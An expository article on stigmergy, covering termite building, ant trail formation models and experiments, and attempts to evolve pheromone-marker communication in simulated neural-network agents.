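# Stigmergic communication among evolved neural-network agents

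## What it means to communicate through a shared environment

Stigmergy is coordination in which one agent changes a shared environment and that change alters what another agent, or the same one, does later. The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the word in 1959 in work on how termites rebuild their nests. Biologists later applied it to ant trails and wasp combs, and computer scientists applied it to robots and software.

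Some researchers have tried to evolve stigmergic communication. They build simulated agents controlled by small neural networks and let them release and detect a chemical that fades over time. They then evolve the networks through mutation and selection, copying those whose agents do best at some task, usually collecting food. The agents have no built-in rule for using the chemical. Researchers want to know whether the agents evolve to use it and, if so, how much it helps them.

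### Agent, medium, trace, response

An ant-like agent on a grid of cells finds food, turns for home and drops a marker in each cell it crosses. Some time after it has entered the nest, a second agent walks into one of those cells, senses the marker and follows the trail. The two never meet, and the second needs no information about who left the markers or why.

*Ledger-State Stigmergy* (Paredes García, 2026), a study of software agents that coordinate through blockchains, uses Francis Heylighen's four parts of stigmergy: an agent that acts, a medium in which traces persist, the trace itself, and a stimulation rule that links the trace to later action. Here the medium is the grid, the trace is the marker, and the rule is the second agent's response, "turn towards the marker". *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism I* (Heylighen, 2016) allows the later action to come from the same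 agent or from others. *Stigmergy* (Heylighen, Busseniers and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer definition, in which traces elicit "complementary" actions. That wording fits successful coordination well, but is a poorer fit for a trail that leads ants to an empty food pile, which works by the same mechanism and does harm.

The trace can be the work itself rather than a marker, as when a half-built wall prompts the next builder to continue it. This is called sematectonic stigmergy, as opposed to the marker-based kind. Paper wasps of the genus *Polistes*, for example, build nests as combs of cells, and a new cell can share one, two or three walls with existing cells. Theraulaz and Bonabeau, in *A Brief History of Stigmergy* (1999), report that a wasp builds at a three-wall site with probability 0.55 and at a two-wall site with probability 0.057. In their simulations, the comb grew lobes and indentations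 when builders filled every such site they came across, but it came out round, like a real nest, when the builders followed the measured probabilities.

Theraulaz and Bonabeau also distinguish between quantitative and qualitative stigmergy. In quantitative stigmergy, more of a stimulus makes the same response more likely, as with a pheromone (a chemical that animals of one species use to affect each other). In qualitative stigmergy, different stimuli trigger different actions, as with the wasps' two-wall and three-wall sites. Most of the experiments with evolved networks use deposited markers of the quantitative kind.

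### Cues, signals and memory

An agent's response to a trace does not show that the trace evolved to inform it. A trace that others can use, but that selection did not favour for informing them, is called a cue. Bumblebee scent-marks are an example. Whenever a bumblebee lands, its feet leave a secretion that other bees detect and can learn to associate with good or bad flowers. Pearce, Giuggioli and Rands (2017), in *Bumblebees can discriminate between scent-marks deposited by conspecifics*, found that bees could even tell their own marks from a nestmate's, and a nestmate's from a stranger's.

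A signal has to meet a stricter test than that. In *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication*, Smit (2016) follows a definition with three conditions: the act or structure affects other organisms, it evolved because of those effects, and it works because the response evolved too. Urine that marks the edge of a territory is an example, and Smit describes how it may have become a signal. Frightened animals urinated when they left the centre of their range, and visitors that noticed the smell learned that the area was occupied. Selection then acted on both the animals that urinated and the visitors that responded, and the urine came to serve as a boundary mark.

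Many signals probably began as cues in this way, which *From Cues to Signals* (Lehmann, Goldman and colleagues, 2014) describes as current theory. Smit explains that a signal that arose directly would need matching mutations in the sender and receiver at the same time. Evolved networks face the same difficulty, because a team benefits from markers only if its agents both drop them and respond to them.

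Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. The calls are direct signalling because they pass from animal to animal and leave nothing behind, so a monkey that arrives ten minutes later learns nothing from them.

External memory is the use of marks to store information for oneself. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single large cell without a brain, leaves a mat of slime as it crawls and avoids slime that it meets later. In *Slime mold uses an externalized spatial “memory” to navigate in complex environments*, Reid, Latty and colleagues (2012) placed a U-shaped barrier between the mould and a well of sugar. Within 120 hours, 96% of 24 moulds reached the sugar on clean dishes, compared with 33% on dishes already coated with slime, which hid each mould's own trail. Without the barrier, moulds did about equally well on both kinds of dish, so the coating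 had not dulled their sense of the sugar.

A single trail can serve several purposes. An ant that follows its own trail back is using it as external memory, while a nestmate that follows the same trail is receiving information from another ant. In a simulation with many agents, the two look alike to an observer, which is one reason researchers have long disagreed about what counts as communication.

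### How a marker field changes

A marker field is the map of how much marker lies in each cell at a given moment. In a typical simulation three things change it at every step: agents deposit, the marker diffuses into neighbouring cells, and a fixed fraction evaporates. On a square grid with eight neighbours to a cell, a common form of the rule is

c(x, t + 1) = (1 − e) × [(1 − d) × c(x, t) + (d / 8) × N(x, t)] + q(x, t)

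where c(x, t) is the amount in cell x at step t, N(x, t) is the total in its eight neighbours, d is the fraction that diffuses away, e is the fraction that evaporates, and q(x, t) is what agents deposit there.

Evaporation is easiest to follow without diffusion. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Aina and Ha, 2025) describes a marker for simulated digging robots that both diffuses and decays, but its decay formula has no diffusion term: the new level is (1 − e) times the old level, plus an increment. After t steps, a fraction (1 − e)^t of a single mark remains. Under steady deposits of q per step, the level c rises until the loss per step, e × c, equals q, so it levels off at q / e.

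| Evaporation per step | A mark halves in about | Left after a 60-step trip | Level under steady deposits of 1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 steps | 0.2% | 10 |
| 0.01 | 69 steps | 55% | 100 |

The halving time is also the time a trail under steady traffic takes to get halfway to its final level, which is 7 steps at the faster rate and 69 at the slower. Slow evaporation therefore gives a stronger trail that takes longer to form and to clear. *Self-Organized Stigmergic Document Maps* uses 1 divided by the evaporation rate as a rule of thumb for the memory of a field. Its rate of 0.015 gives 67 steps, after which 36% of a mark remains.

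Diffusion moves marker without destroying it. In the ant simulation of *Why and How do Complex Systems Self-Organize at All* (2024), 70% of the marker in a cell goes to the eight neighbours at each step and 30% stays. If one cell starts with 100 units and 10% of all marker evaporates per step, the cell holds 27 units after one step and each neighbour holds about 7.9. After two steps the cell holds about 12, although 81 units are still on the grid. The mark is now fainter at its centre but easier for an ant passing to the side to find.

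Evaporation also makes a trail uneven. If an ant drops equal amounts as it walks home from food, the marks nearest the food are the oldest and have evaporated most, so a single fresh trail is strongest at the nest end. An ant that followed the trail towards stronger marks would end up at the nest. The same simulation makes each deposit 10% smaller than the one before. If the first deposit is at the food, this exactly cancels evaporation of 0.1, and the trail is equally strong along its length (ignoring diffusion). If evaporation is any slower, the trail gets stronger towards the food.

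Designers use different rules for decay. In *Stigmergic Independent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2019), the marker spreads only after a new deposit and decays only at positions that agents already occupy, so a mark at an unoccupied position would keep its strength.

### What decay erases and what it prevents

In software, evaporation serves to make paths to outdated information fade, as Weyns and Oquendo (2019) explain in *An Architectural Style for Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*. The effect is easy to see in NetLogo's *Ants*, a 1997 simulation by Uri Wilensky that later experimenters have often borrowed. Once the ants have emptied the nearest food pile, they stop renewing the trail to it, the trail disappears, and they are free to find the next pile. On a blockchain, however, Paredes García points out that a stale trace stays on the ledger unless a programmer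 has written an expiry rule.

The same fading puts a limit on how far apart in time two agents can be. If agents can detect nothing below some threshold, a deposit of size q stays readable for ln(q / threshold) / −ln(1 − e) steps. Bauduin, in *Ants*, a conversion of Wilensky's model to the programming language R, has ants deposit 60 units, sets evaporation at 0.1, and lets ants respond only to levels from 0.05 up to 2. Leaving diffusion out, a single deposit would be too strong to guide anyone for the first 32 steps, readable from step 33 to step 67, and then lost. At an evaporation rate of 0.01 it would last about 700 steps. (The reader may also set the limit: according to *Humans Share More Preferences for Floral Phenotypes With Pollinators Than With Pests*, bumblebee scent marks can last over 24 hours, but the bees appear to stop using them within one.)

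Heavier traffic can keep a trail from fading away. According to NetLogo's notes on the model, distant food needs a larger "critical number" of ants because the trail has longer to fade before an ant reinforces it. Suppose each ant crosses a given cell once every 60 steps and the evaporation rate is 0.1 per step. With one ant, the mark falls to 0.2% of a deposit before the ant renews it. With ten evenly spaced ants, one passes every 6 steps, and once the trail has built up, the mark never falls below 1.1 deposits, about 600 times the low point with one ant. Theraulaz and Bonabeau describe the consequence in real colonies that recruit by trail, which settle on the nearest source when foragers find several independently.

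### A network that reads and writes markers

In Wilensky's model, the programmer wrote the rules for the ants' behaviour. *Emergent Communication Enhances Foraging Behaviour in Evolved Swarms* (Jimenez-Romero, Yegenoglu and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar world but replaces the rules with a neural network small enough to describe in full.

The ant's network has twelve input neurons. Three detect marker to the left, ahead and to the right, and three detect the nest's scent in the same directions. Five more register food ahead, a wall ahead, a collision, a reward (touching food or bringing it home) and being on the nest. The last supplies a small constant current that keeps the network active. The inputs feed twenty middle neurons, which also connect to one another, and these feed four output neurons that turn the ant left, turn it right, move it forward and drop marker. Each neuron accumulates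 the current that reaches it, fires a pulse when the total crosses a threshold, and resets. Each of the 720 connections has a weight (how strongly a pulse pushes the next neuron towards or away from firing) and a delay, so 1,440 numbers determine the ant's behaviour.

If the pathway from "marker on the left" to "turn left" has positive weights, the ant steers towards the marker. If the net effect is negative, it avoids the marker, and if the weights are near zero, the ant ignores the marker.

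The sensor compares three cells in front of the ant, and only the neuron for the strongest one fires, with the middle neuron winning ties. The network therefore gets a direction but no measure of strength. Evaporation lowers all three cells by the same fraction, so by itself it would never make an old trail undetectable to the ant. Evaporation matters because it lets fresh deposits outweigh old ones.

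Neuroevolution is a search for good values of those 1,440 numbers (some versions also change the wiring, which Jimenez-Romero and colleagues held fixed). The program starts with 32 networks whose numbers are random. It puts 15 copies of one network into 15 ants, runs the colony for up to 2,000 steps and computes a single score, called fitness. It does the same for the other 31 networks. The colony gains 220 points when an ant brings food home and 1.5 when an ant touches food. It loses 0.25 points for each move, 0.02 for each turn and 0.05 for each drop of marker. If it collects all the food early, it gains 30 points for every step remaining.

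The program then copies the high-scoring networks, often blending the numbers of two parents, and mutates some of the copies by adding random noise to a few of their numbers. The new networks go through the same test with the nest in a new place, so that memorising one layout doesn't help. The experimenters ran this for 1,700 generations.

The score includes no reward for marking or following, and each drop of marker lowers it slightly. One delivery of food offsets 4,400 drops. Using the marker can therefore raise the score only by increasing food deliveries. The networks' response to the marker changed as they evolved. In the best network of generation 10, sensing marker on the left went with turning left less often (a correlation of −0.21). By generation 1,600, it went with turning left more often (0.22).

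### Whose score counts

The 15 ants in each colony run copies of one network, which makes them a clonal team. No ant can gain by exploiting another, because the colony is scored as a whole and contains only one network. The experimenter could instead have mixed different networks in a team or scored each ant separately.

Suppose that in a team of ten, each agent that marks loses 1 point and gives each of the other nine half a point. If all ten mark, each scores 3.5. If only five mark, each marker scores 1 and each non-marker scores 2.5. An algorithm that copies the best individuals (individual selection) will therefore copy the non-markers until nobody marks and everybody scores zero. An algorithm that copies the teams with the highest totals (group selection) will copy the team of ten markers, which scores 35, rather than the mixed team, which scores 17.5.

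Experimenters can choose a team's make-up separately from the level of selection. Waibel and colleagues (2009), whose design Jimenez-Romero and colleagues summarise, tested individual and collective selection with both uniform and mixed teams in three versions of a foraging task. In nature no experimenter chooses the level of selection, and Smit argues that a signalling system is stable only if sender and receiver both benefit. An evolved clonal team meets that condition by design, so its success with markers is weak evidence that markers would also work among agents whose interests differ.

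### What the designer supplies

In these experiments, the designer normally supplies much of what "emergent" communication requires, including the marker, the rule by which it spreads and fades, a sensor for it and an action that deposits it. Evolution determines when agents deposit the marker and what they do when they meet a deposit. Jimenez-Romero and colleagues also supplied a nest scent, so their ants could find the way home without any marker, and a sensor that already compared left with right.

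The ready-made deposit action may ease the problem of the two matching mutations. A network with random weights is likely to drop marker occasionally, and these drops show where ants have been. If ants linger near food or the nest, following the marker can be useful even before selection has tuned the depositing. Selection can then act on the depositing too, which can turn the cue into a signal.

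Some designs rule out that last step. In Aina and Ha's system, which trains agents by reward instead of evolving them, an agent updates the marker map automatically every time it moves. Training can change where the agent goes and how it responds to the map, but not whether it leaves a mark.

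## What termites and ants showed, 1959 to the 1990s

Termite workers build a nest many times their own size without a plan or a supervisor. In 1959, Grassé, who worked with termites of the genera *Bellicositermes* and *Cubitermes*, proposed that the work stays coordinated because each worker responds to what has already been built. A termite that meets a certain arrangement of soil adds a pellet to it, and the new arrangement prompts the next act, from the same termite or another.

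In a 1997 review of self-organisation (order that arises from local interactions without central control) in insect colonies, Bonabeau, Theraulaz and colleagues contrast stigmergy with building from a recipe, in which an insect carries out a fixed sequence of acts. A recipe no longer fits if a wall collapses or another worker has already done the next step, but a worker that responds to the soil in front of it can continue from whatever is there.

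### Soil, scent and shape

Grassé's explanation works whether a termite responds to the shape of the soil or to a chemical in it. Evidence for a chemical comes from a 1979 thesis by O. H. Bruinsma, which Bonabeau and colleagues summarise. *Macrotermes* termites build with soil pellets that carry a pheromone. At first the workers drop pellets at random. Once a heap happens to reach a critical size, the pheromone diffusing from it attracts more workers, who add more soil and pheromone, and a pillar rises. If too few workers follow this same rule, the pheromone disappears between visits and no pillar forms.

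The royal chamber, which workers build around the queen, allowed a more direct test of scent against shape. A *Macrotermes subhyalinus* queen gives off a pheromone that weakens with distance, and workers deposit soil where its concentration falls within a certain range. When experimenters put a freshly killed queen in various positions, workers built walls at a roughly constant distance from her body, following its outline. Workers built nothing around a wax dummy of the queen, so her shape alone was not enough. This is good evidence that workers respond to the queen's scent, but it does not show what draws them to a fresh pellet. Each new pellet adds height and scent in the same place, so a pillar would grow whichever attracted them.

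Mizumoto, Kobayashi and Matsuura (2015), in *Emergence of intercolonial variation in termite shelter tube patterns*, assumed that the building material contains a pheromone. They kept groups of 50 or 400 workers of a Japanese termite, *Reticulitermes speratus*, in plastic containers for 30 days. Some groups built long covered tubes and others only spread flat mats, and the patterns differed between the five colonies that supplied the workers. In the paper's simulation, an exponent set how strongly workers favoured building where there was more pheromone. An exponent of 1 spread the work out and produced mats, while an exponent of 3 concentrated it and produced tubes, most clearly when few workers were building.

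In that simulation 70% of the pheromone evaporated at every step, so in effect it marked the newest work. Any other cue that is strongest in new construction and fades quickly, such as moisture, would have produced the same patterns. The match with real tubes supports the idea that recent building attracts more building, but it is weak evidence that a chemical is responsible.

### Two branches of equal length

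Around 1990, Jean-Louis Deneubourg, Goss and colleagues studied the same kind of feedback in Argentine ants (*Linepithema humile*). They connected a colony to food with a bridge that split into two branches and rejoined. Each ant had to choose a branch on the way out and again on the way back, and the researchers counted the ants on each branch.

When the two branches were equally long, the first ants chose between them at random. By chance, a few more ants took one branch and left more pheromone on it, which attracted more ants, who added to it. Eventually most of the ants used that branch.

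Deneubourg's group described an ant's choice at the fork with a formula now known as the choice function:

P(A) = (k + A)^n / ((k + A)^n + (k + B)^n)

P(A) is the probability that the next ant takes branch A, and A and B are the amounts of pheromone on the two branches. Nobody could measure the pheromone directly, so modellers usually counted each ant that had crossed a branch as one mark. The constant k sets how much pheromone it takes to shift the choice noticeably from 50/50. The exponent n sets how strongly ants favour the better-marked branch, as the exponent in the termite simulation does for building sites.

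Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues (2012), in *Individual rules for trail pattern formation in Argentine ants (Linepithema humile)*, list the exponents that earlier researchers had fitted. An exponent of about 2 reproduced the Argentine ants' behaviour on the bridge, and Deneubourg, Goss and R. Beckers later found about 2 for the black garden ant, *Lasius niger*. An experiment with ants moving in a corridor gave 4. Modellers have tried several values of k, including 0, 2 and 20 in simulations in *The Trail Less Traveled*.

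If k = 20 and n = 2, and there are ten marks on A and none on B, the chance of choosing A is 30² / (30² + 20²), or 69%. With a hundred marks on A, it is 120² / (120² + 20²), or 97%. If n were 1, the chances would be 60% and 86%.

### Why a small lead grows

If branch A has 60% of the marks, its share will tend to rise when the next ant's probability of taking A is above 60%, and to fall when it is below. The result depends on both the exponent and the total amount of marking, as these figures for k = 20 show.

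| Marks on A and B | A's share of the marks | Next ant takes A if n = 1 | Next ant takes A if n = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 8 | 60% | 53% | 57% |
| 24 and 16 | 60% | 55% | 60% |
| 120 and 80 | 60% | 58% | 66% |

With n = 1, the lead shrinks however many marks there are. With n = 2, it shrinks while marks are few, roughly holds at 40 marks and grows beyond that. In general, near an even split, if the branches hold M marks in total, one extra percentage point in A's share raises the chance of choosing A by nM / (M + 2k) percentage points. A small lead grows only if that figure is above 1, which requires n above 1 and M above 2k / (n − 1).

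This threshold depends on traffic because, with evaporation, the total amount of marker levels off where deposits balance losses. For n = 2, the two branches settle at either equal amounts or amounts whose product is k². With k = 20, they settle at 40 and 10 if the total is 50 marks, and at 198 and 2 if it is 200. With a total below 40, they stay even and no trail stands out. *The modelling cycle for collective animal behaviour* describes a similar progression in real colonies, in bridge experiments where each branch led to a different food source. As more ants left the nest, the colony went from choosing at random to using one trail, and then to using two when the food became crowded.

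### The short branch, and getting stuck on the long one

In *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant*, Goss, Aron and colleagues (1989) gave colonies a choice between two branches of different lengths. Colonies usually chose the shorter one, though no ant compared the two. Ants that took the short branch finished the trip sooner, so pheromone built up there first.

Suppose one branch takes a minute to cross and the other takes two, and one ant sets out on each. After a minute the first ant is at the food, where only the short branch carries any marks, so she is slightly more likely to go back that way. If she does, she reaches the nest after two minutes and has marked the short branch twice. By then the other ant has just reached the food and has marked the long branch once. The next ants to leave the nest find two marks on the short branch and one on the long branch, and the feedback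 enlarges the difference.

This works best if ants mark in both directions, as Argentine ants do. Aron and Pasteels recorded ants crossing a 15 cm cardboard bridge and described how a trail back to the nest forms even while workers are exploring. Perna and colleagues report another experiment, in which 31% of ants heading towards food marked a 2 cm stretch of bridge after 10 minutes, and 26% after 20 minutes.

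The same feedback can keep a colony stuck with a bad choice. If experimenters open the short branch only after the long one has collected a hundred marks, then with k = 20 and n = 2, each ant has a 3% chance of trying the short branch, and the ants that take the long one renew its trail. Bonabeau and colleagues report that Argentine ants did not switch to a short branch that opened later. Evaporation clears the trail to an exhausted food pile because ants stop using it, but it helps little here because the long branch still leads to food.

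*Lasius niger* does better because its foragers also rely on their own memory of direction. An ant in the middle of the long branch often finds itself heading almost at right angles to its goal and turns back. The combination of these U-turns and the trail led colonies to choose the short branch consistently.

Crowding can also make a colony switch trails. In simulations for *Negative Feedback Enables Fast and Flexible Collective Decision-Making in Ants*, the first food patch had room for 8 ants at a time and a later one had room for 24. Colonies with as few as 150 foragers switched to the roomier patch because enough ants found the first one full. When the patches had room for 72 and 216, only colonies with more than about 2,000 foragers switched. Pharaoh's ants (*Monomorium pharaonis*) also put a repellent "no entry" mark on the unrewarding branch of a fork. *The Bayesian superorganism*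 suggests that this mark may keep an attractive trail from growing too strong.

### What a single ant does

Researchers had fitted the exponent of 2 to the traffic of whole colonies. Perna and colleagues pointed out that several different individual rules could produce the same traffic, so the exponent did not establish that each ant responds disproportionately to a stronger trail. They filmed Argentine ants exploring an empty arena, estimated the pheromone at each spot from the number of ants that had passed, and compared this estimate with how each ant then turned. Their data contained about 600,000 tracking events.

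Ants turned towards the side with more pheromone, by an angle of roughly

35° × (L − R) / (L + R)

where L and R are the amounts within a centimetre ahead on the left and the right. An ant with 60% of the pheromone on its left would turn left by 7° on average. The response depends on the proportion and not on the absolute amount, a pattern called Weber's law, and it is linear, like the choice function with n = 1. Yet when Perna and colleagues put simulated ants with this rule on a double bridge, about 70% of the traffic ended up on one branch.

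The explanation lies in the randomness of the ants' movement. An ant takes many steps before it reaches the fork, and each step combines a small bias towards the stronger side with a random error. The biases add up in proportion to the number of steps, whereas the errors partly cancel and grow only with its square root. The probability of ending up on the left is then

P(left) = ½ × [1 + erf(g × (L − R) / (L + R))]

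where erf is the error function, an S-shaped curve that comes from the normal distribution, and g gets larger with more steps and smaller with more noise. With g at 1.77, an ant that finds 60% of the pheromone on the left goes left 69% of the time. The choice function with n = 2 gives the same figure when k is negligible. A colony can therefore behave as if n were 2 although each ant's turning response is proportional, and an evolved controller would not need a disproportionate response of its own for trails to form.

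### Too few ants for a trail

If a trail needs a minimum of traffic, small colonies should be unable to keep one going. Beekman, Sumpter and Ratnieks (2001), in *Phase transition between disordered and ordered foraging in Pharaoh's ants*, tested this by varying the size of the colony. Their model follows x, the number of ants at a food source, in a colony of n ants (n is no longer the exponent here):

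dx/dt = (α + βx)(n − x) − sx / (s + x)

The first term is the rate at which ants reach the food. Each ant not yet there finds it by luck at rate α, or by following the trail at rate βx, which rises with the number of ants already using the trail. The second term is the rate at which ants lose the trail. Each ant on the trail loses it at rate s / (s + x), so a busier trail is easier to stay on.

These examples use the illustrative values α = 0.001, β = 0.00015 and s = 10. In a colony of 700 with 20 ants at the food, 2.7 ants arrive and 6.7 drop out per unit of time, and the trail dies away. With 100 ants at the food, 9.6 arrive and 9.1 drop out, and the trail grows. The same colony can therefore have a lasting trail or none, depending on how many ants are at the food to begin with. In a colony of 300, even 100 ants at the food are not enough, since 3.2 arrive and 9.1 drop out.

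Myers (2006), in *Phase Transitions in Insect Populations*, recounts the experiments, in which Beekman and colleagues placed a feeder of sugar solution 50 cm from the nest. In colonies of fewer than 600 ants, the number at the feeder did not rise. In larger colonies it tended to rise, though not in every trial. The experimenters then gave some colonies a head start by putting the feeder next to the nest until 20 to 40 ants were feeding, then moving it to 50 cm. Colonies of 300 still showed no significant increase. In colonies of 700, the number at the feeder rose by an average of 4.6 ants with the head start and 2.6 without it, each with a spread of 3.3.

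The firmer result is that small colonies could not maintain a trail even when they began with one. The evidence that medium-sized colonies had two stable states is weaker, because the difference of two ants is smaller than the spread. Myers also notes that some colonies may have contained more foragers than others, which could explain part of the variation between trials.

Comparisons between species fit the idea of a minimum colony size. Beckers, Goss and colleagues, in *Colony size, communication and ant foraging strategy*, found that species with small colonies tend to recruit nestmates one or a few at a time, while those with larger colonies rely more on chemical trails. In the model in *Recruitment Strategies and Colony Size in Ants*, every recruitment method has a minimum colony size.

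### How a trail straightens and bends

The bridge gives ants two fixed routes, but on open ground a trail can take any shape. *Stigmergic optimal transport* (Krishnan and Mahadevan, 2026) models how repeated journeys could improve a trail. Its simulated agents follow an existing trail from a source to a target, with some random error in their steering, and deposit pheromone on the way back. These deposits shift the trail slightly, and the next agents follow the shifted trail. The agents steer by relative differences in pheromone, as Perna and colleagues' ants do.

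On uniform ground, curved trails became straight over successive cycles. Where the ground changed from fast to slow, the trails bent at the boundary, as light does when it enters glass. They followed Snell's law,

ν₁ sin θ₁ = ν₂ sin θ₂

where ν is the slowness of the ground (how long it takes to cover a given distance) and θ is the angle between the trail and a line perpendicular to the boundary. In one simulation the ground on the far side was ten times slower. A trail that met this boundary at 60° would continue at about 5°, and so cross the slow ground almost by the shortest way. This is the quickest route overall, and experimenters have observed similar bends in the trails of real ants.

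Agents that followed the trail too loosely wandered, and no clear route formed. Following it too closely made them reinforce early detours before a better route could appear, much the same problem that arises when a short branch is added late.

Krishnan and Mahadevan's agents also had help that ants may not have. Besides the rule for following pheromone, a second steering term turns them in whichever direction shortens the travel time. The program calculates this correction by working backwards along simulated journeys. The model therefore shows that trails can carry improvements from one journey to the next, but not how an ant would produce the corrections.

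### What an ant leaves behind

All these models simplify the deposits, usually by treating every mark as the same size. Poissonnier, Amichot and colleagues (2026), in *Imaging the building blocks of ant pheromone communication*, made the first direct images of single deposits. They let *Lasius niger* workers walk over a glass bridge to a drop of sugar water, then measured the thickness of the deposits by how much they delayed light passing through them.

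A typical deposit had a volume of about one picolitre. Most of that evaporated within seconds, leaving a dry patch less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick. The researchers followed one patch for over an hour and found that it lost only about another 10% of its volume, with a time constant of 63 minutes. Some residue remained the next day. They think the part that evaporated slowly is probably isocoumarin, a compound that makes these ants follow trails. At that rate, half of this part would be gone in about 44 minutes, which agrees well with earlier reports that ants follow a trail on glass for up to 45 minutes. A constant rate of evaporation may therefore be a fair approximation for the active ingredient, though not for the whole deposit.

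The assumption that all marks are equal is less accurate. Deposits from five ants varied more than twentyfold in volume, and about 90% of the variation was between individuals. Some marking gestures also left no mark. One ant touched its abdomen to the glass seven times, but the researchers found only six deposits. The sample was small and came from a single colony, so it can't establish whether some ants consistently leave larger deposits.

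If ants leave unequal amounts of pheromone, counting ants is an unreliable way to estimate a trail's strength. Suppose one ant leaves 20 units on branch A and another leaves 1 unit on branch B. With k = 20 and n = 2, the next ant has a 78% chance of taking A, even though one ant has crossed each branch. A single ant that marks heavily could therefore determine early which branch the colony adopts. Perna and colleagues also assumed uniform marking when they estimated pheromone from traffic. They argued that random variation would only add noise to their results, which is more plausible for a well-used trail than for one that only a few ants have crossed.

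### How the rules arose

Bonabeau and colleagues state that self-organisation explains how a colony produces a pattern, but not why the behaviour behind it evolved. They suggest that selection could have acted on traits such as the thresholds at which insects respond, what they do in response, and the chemistry of the pheromone. For instance, a trail takes more ants to maintain if its pheromone evaporates quickly, so the pheromone's volatility may have evolved together with colony size.

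The trail experiments could not test such ideas, because the ants already laid and followed trails. Researchers cannot tell from an exponent fitted to the ants' traffic whether their ancestors responded more weakly, or whether ants followed one another's traces before they began laying trails. To find out how marking and following could evolve together, researchers needed populations that did neither at the start.

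## First attempts to evolve marker use, 1990 to 2006

Around 1990, Robert Collins and David Jefferson tried to evolve cooperative foraging in a simulation called AntFarm. Its ants had neural networks and could drop and smell a pheromone. A colony's reproductive success depended on how much food its ants carried to the nest. The colonies evolved, but Collins and Jefferson concluded that they had not observed cooperative foraging, according to Kawamura's *Design Method of Pheromone Style Communication for Coordinated Agents Systems* (2000).

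### AntFarm's networks

Collins and Jefferson (1990), in *An Artificial Neural Network Representation for Artificial Organisms*, described each connection in an ant's neural network by a short code for its location and strength. They joined these codes into a string of bits. The genetic algorithm, a program that mutates and recombines such strings, could therefore change the network's wiring as well as its connection strengths.

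Panait and Luke's *A Pheromone-Based Utility Model for Collaborative Foraging* explains that AntFarm's ants used a single pheromone for trails to food and had a compass that pointed them along the shortest path back to the nest. An ant with a compass can forage alone by wandering until it finds food and then heading home. The pheromone could help only by bringing other ants to the food sooner.

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Swarm Retrieval with Evolving Neural Network*, Vaughan considers AntFarm technically limited because its networks were of a basic, conventional kind and evolution could not change the number of neurons or connections. These limits might have mattered, but AntFarm's research group had evolved capable controllers for another task. In *The Genesys System*, Jefferson, Collins and colleagues evolved simulated ants to follow a broken trail, and the ants were nearly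 perfect after 100 to 200 generations. That trail was there from the start, whereas AntFarm's ants had to evolve both laying a trail and following it.

### Why neither half evolves alone

Depositing markers and responding to them are each useless without the other. Suppose a colony that does neither collects 100 units of food. A mutant colony that only deposits markers collects 98, because depositing takes time, so selection removes it. A mutant colony that only follows markers finds none and still collects 100. A colony that does both collects 130, but selection favors neither behavior without the other.

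Chance habits in the starting population can greatly affect how long marker use takes to evolve. If depositing pheromone and following it each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in a new network, both appear together in one network in a million. With 100 new networks per generation, that takes about 10,000 generations on average. But if 10 of the 100 networks already tend to follow pheromone by accident, one of those 10 will start depositing it about once every 100 generations.

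If ants deposit at random, their marks carry no information about food, and a network that responds to them may do worse than one that ignores them. Selection may then weaken the response before useful depositing evolves.

Leaving markers and responding to them need not evolve at the same pace. In *Ant Colony*, an undated personal project with evolved neural networks, colonies clearly learned to drop pheromone while holding food, but their use of trails evolved only partly. Even after 7,000 generations, a colony might search only one side of its nest. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that useful deposits do not guarantee a good response.

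### Heavy food and two armies

Azuma Ohuchi's group at Hokkaido University tried to evolve both the leaving of markers and the response to them from scratch. *Ants War with Evolutive Pheromone Style Communication* (Kawamura, Yamamoto and colleagues, 1999) introduced a game between two teams of simulated ants, which Kawamura's thesis describes in full. Food lies along the middle of a grid, and each team tries to move it over its own goal line. The food is heavy, so it moves quickly only if many ants push it.

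The ants have no compass and don't need one, because an ant's push always counts towards the goal of its own colour, white or black. An ant only has to find food and push.

In the first version, each team had 50 ants running copies of one network. Nine inputs registered whether the ant was touching food, whether a teammate was in the cell in front, behind, to the right or to the left, and how much of the team's own pheromone was in each of those four cells. The inputs fed seven hidden (middle) neurons, and these fed seven outputs: four moves, staying put, pushing and dropping pheromone. The stronger an output, the more likely the ant was to take that action.

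Kawamura used no fitness function because he did not want to decide in advance how the ants should behave. The program picked two random pairs from a pool of 20 networks and played each pair against each other. It deleted the losers and replaced them with altered copies of the winners. It repeated this for 50,000 steps.

Seven runs produced three kinds of team. One kind drifted about and hardly used pheromone. Another lined up in bars, with each ant pushing against the teammate on its left. If the leftmost ant was not touching food, it dropped pheromone, which made the others move off and broke the deadlock. The third kind marched, backing away where pheromone was weak and advancing where it was strong, which carried the ants to new food after an item had gone.

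Kawamura then played these teams against one another, 400 games per pairing. The marchers beat the drifters 380 to 20, but the drifters beat the bar-formers 372 to 28, so using pheromone did not guarantee success. The marchers' wins are also weak evidence that their pheromone helped, because the teams also differed in how they moved and pushed.

### Attraction, repulsion and a lone ant's advantage

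For a closer look, Kawamura removed the hidden neurons and added an input that signalled contact with a teammate that was pushing. This left 77 weights, including those from a constant input, and each affected only one action. He also replaced the pheromone sensors with on-off sensors, each more likely to switch on if its cell held more pheromone than the average of the four neighbouring cells. The designer had therefore built part of the gradient detection into the sensors.

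Two opposite systems evolved from this design. In one, ants dropped pheromone when they touched food and moved towards stronger pheromone, so teammates gathered at the food. In the other, ants dropped it almost anywhere except beside food and moved away from it, which kept them from searching the same ground again.

Kawamura traced the difference to chance differences among the starting networks. Some may have tended to deposit near food or to approach pheromone, and others to deposit everywhere or to avoid it. Selection then amplified whichever habit helped. Kawamura, Yamamoto and Ohuchi (2001), in *Investigation of Evolutionary Pheromone Communication Based on External Measurement*, found that as pheromone influenced the ants' actions more, depositing also became more closely linked to the ants' circumstances. Depositing and responding thus seem to have improved in small steps, each making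 the other more useful.

Kawamura also ran a lesion test, in which evolved teams played against identical teams that could not deposit pheromone. With the attractive pheromone, a single ant that could deposit won about 70% of its games. It had no teammates to inform, so the pheromone served as external memory. An ant that lost track of the food could find it again from its own mark. The winning rate rose with team size and approached 100% above 30 ants a side. Kawamura took this as evidence of communication, reasoning that a purely private benefit would not depend on the number of ants.

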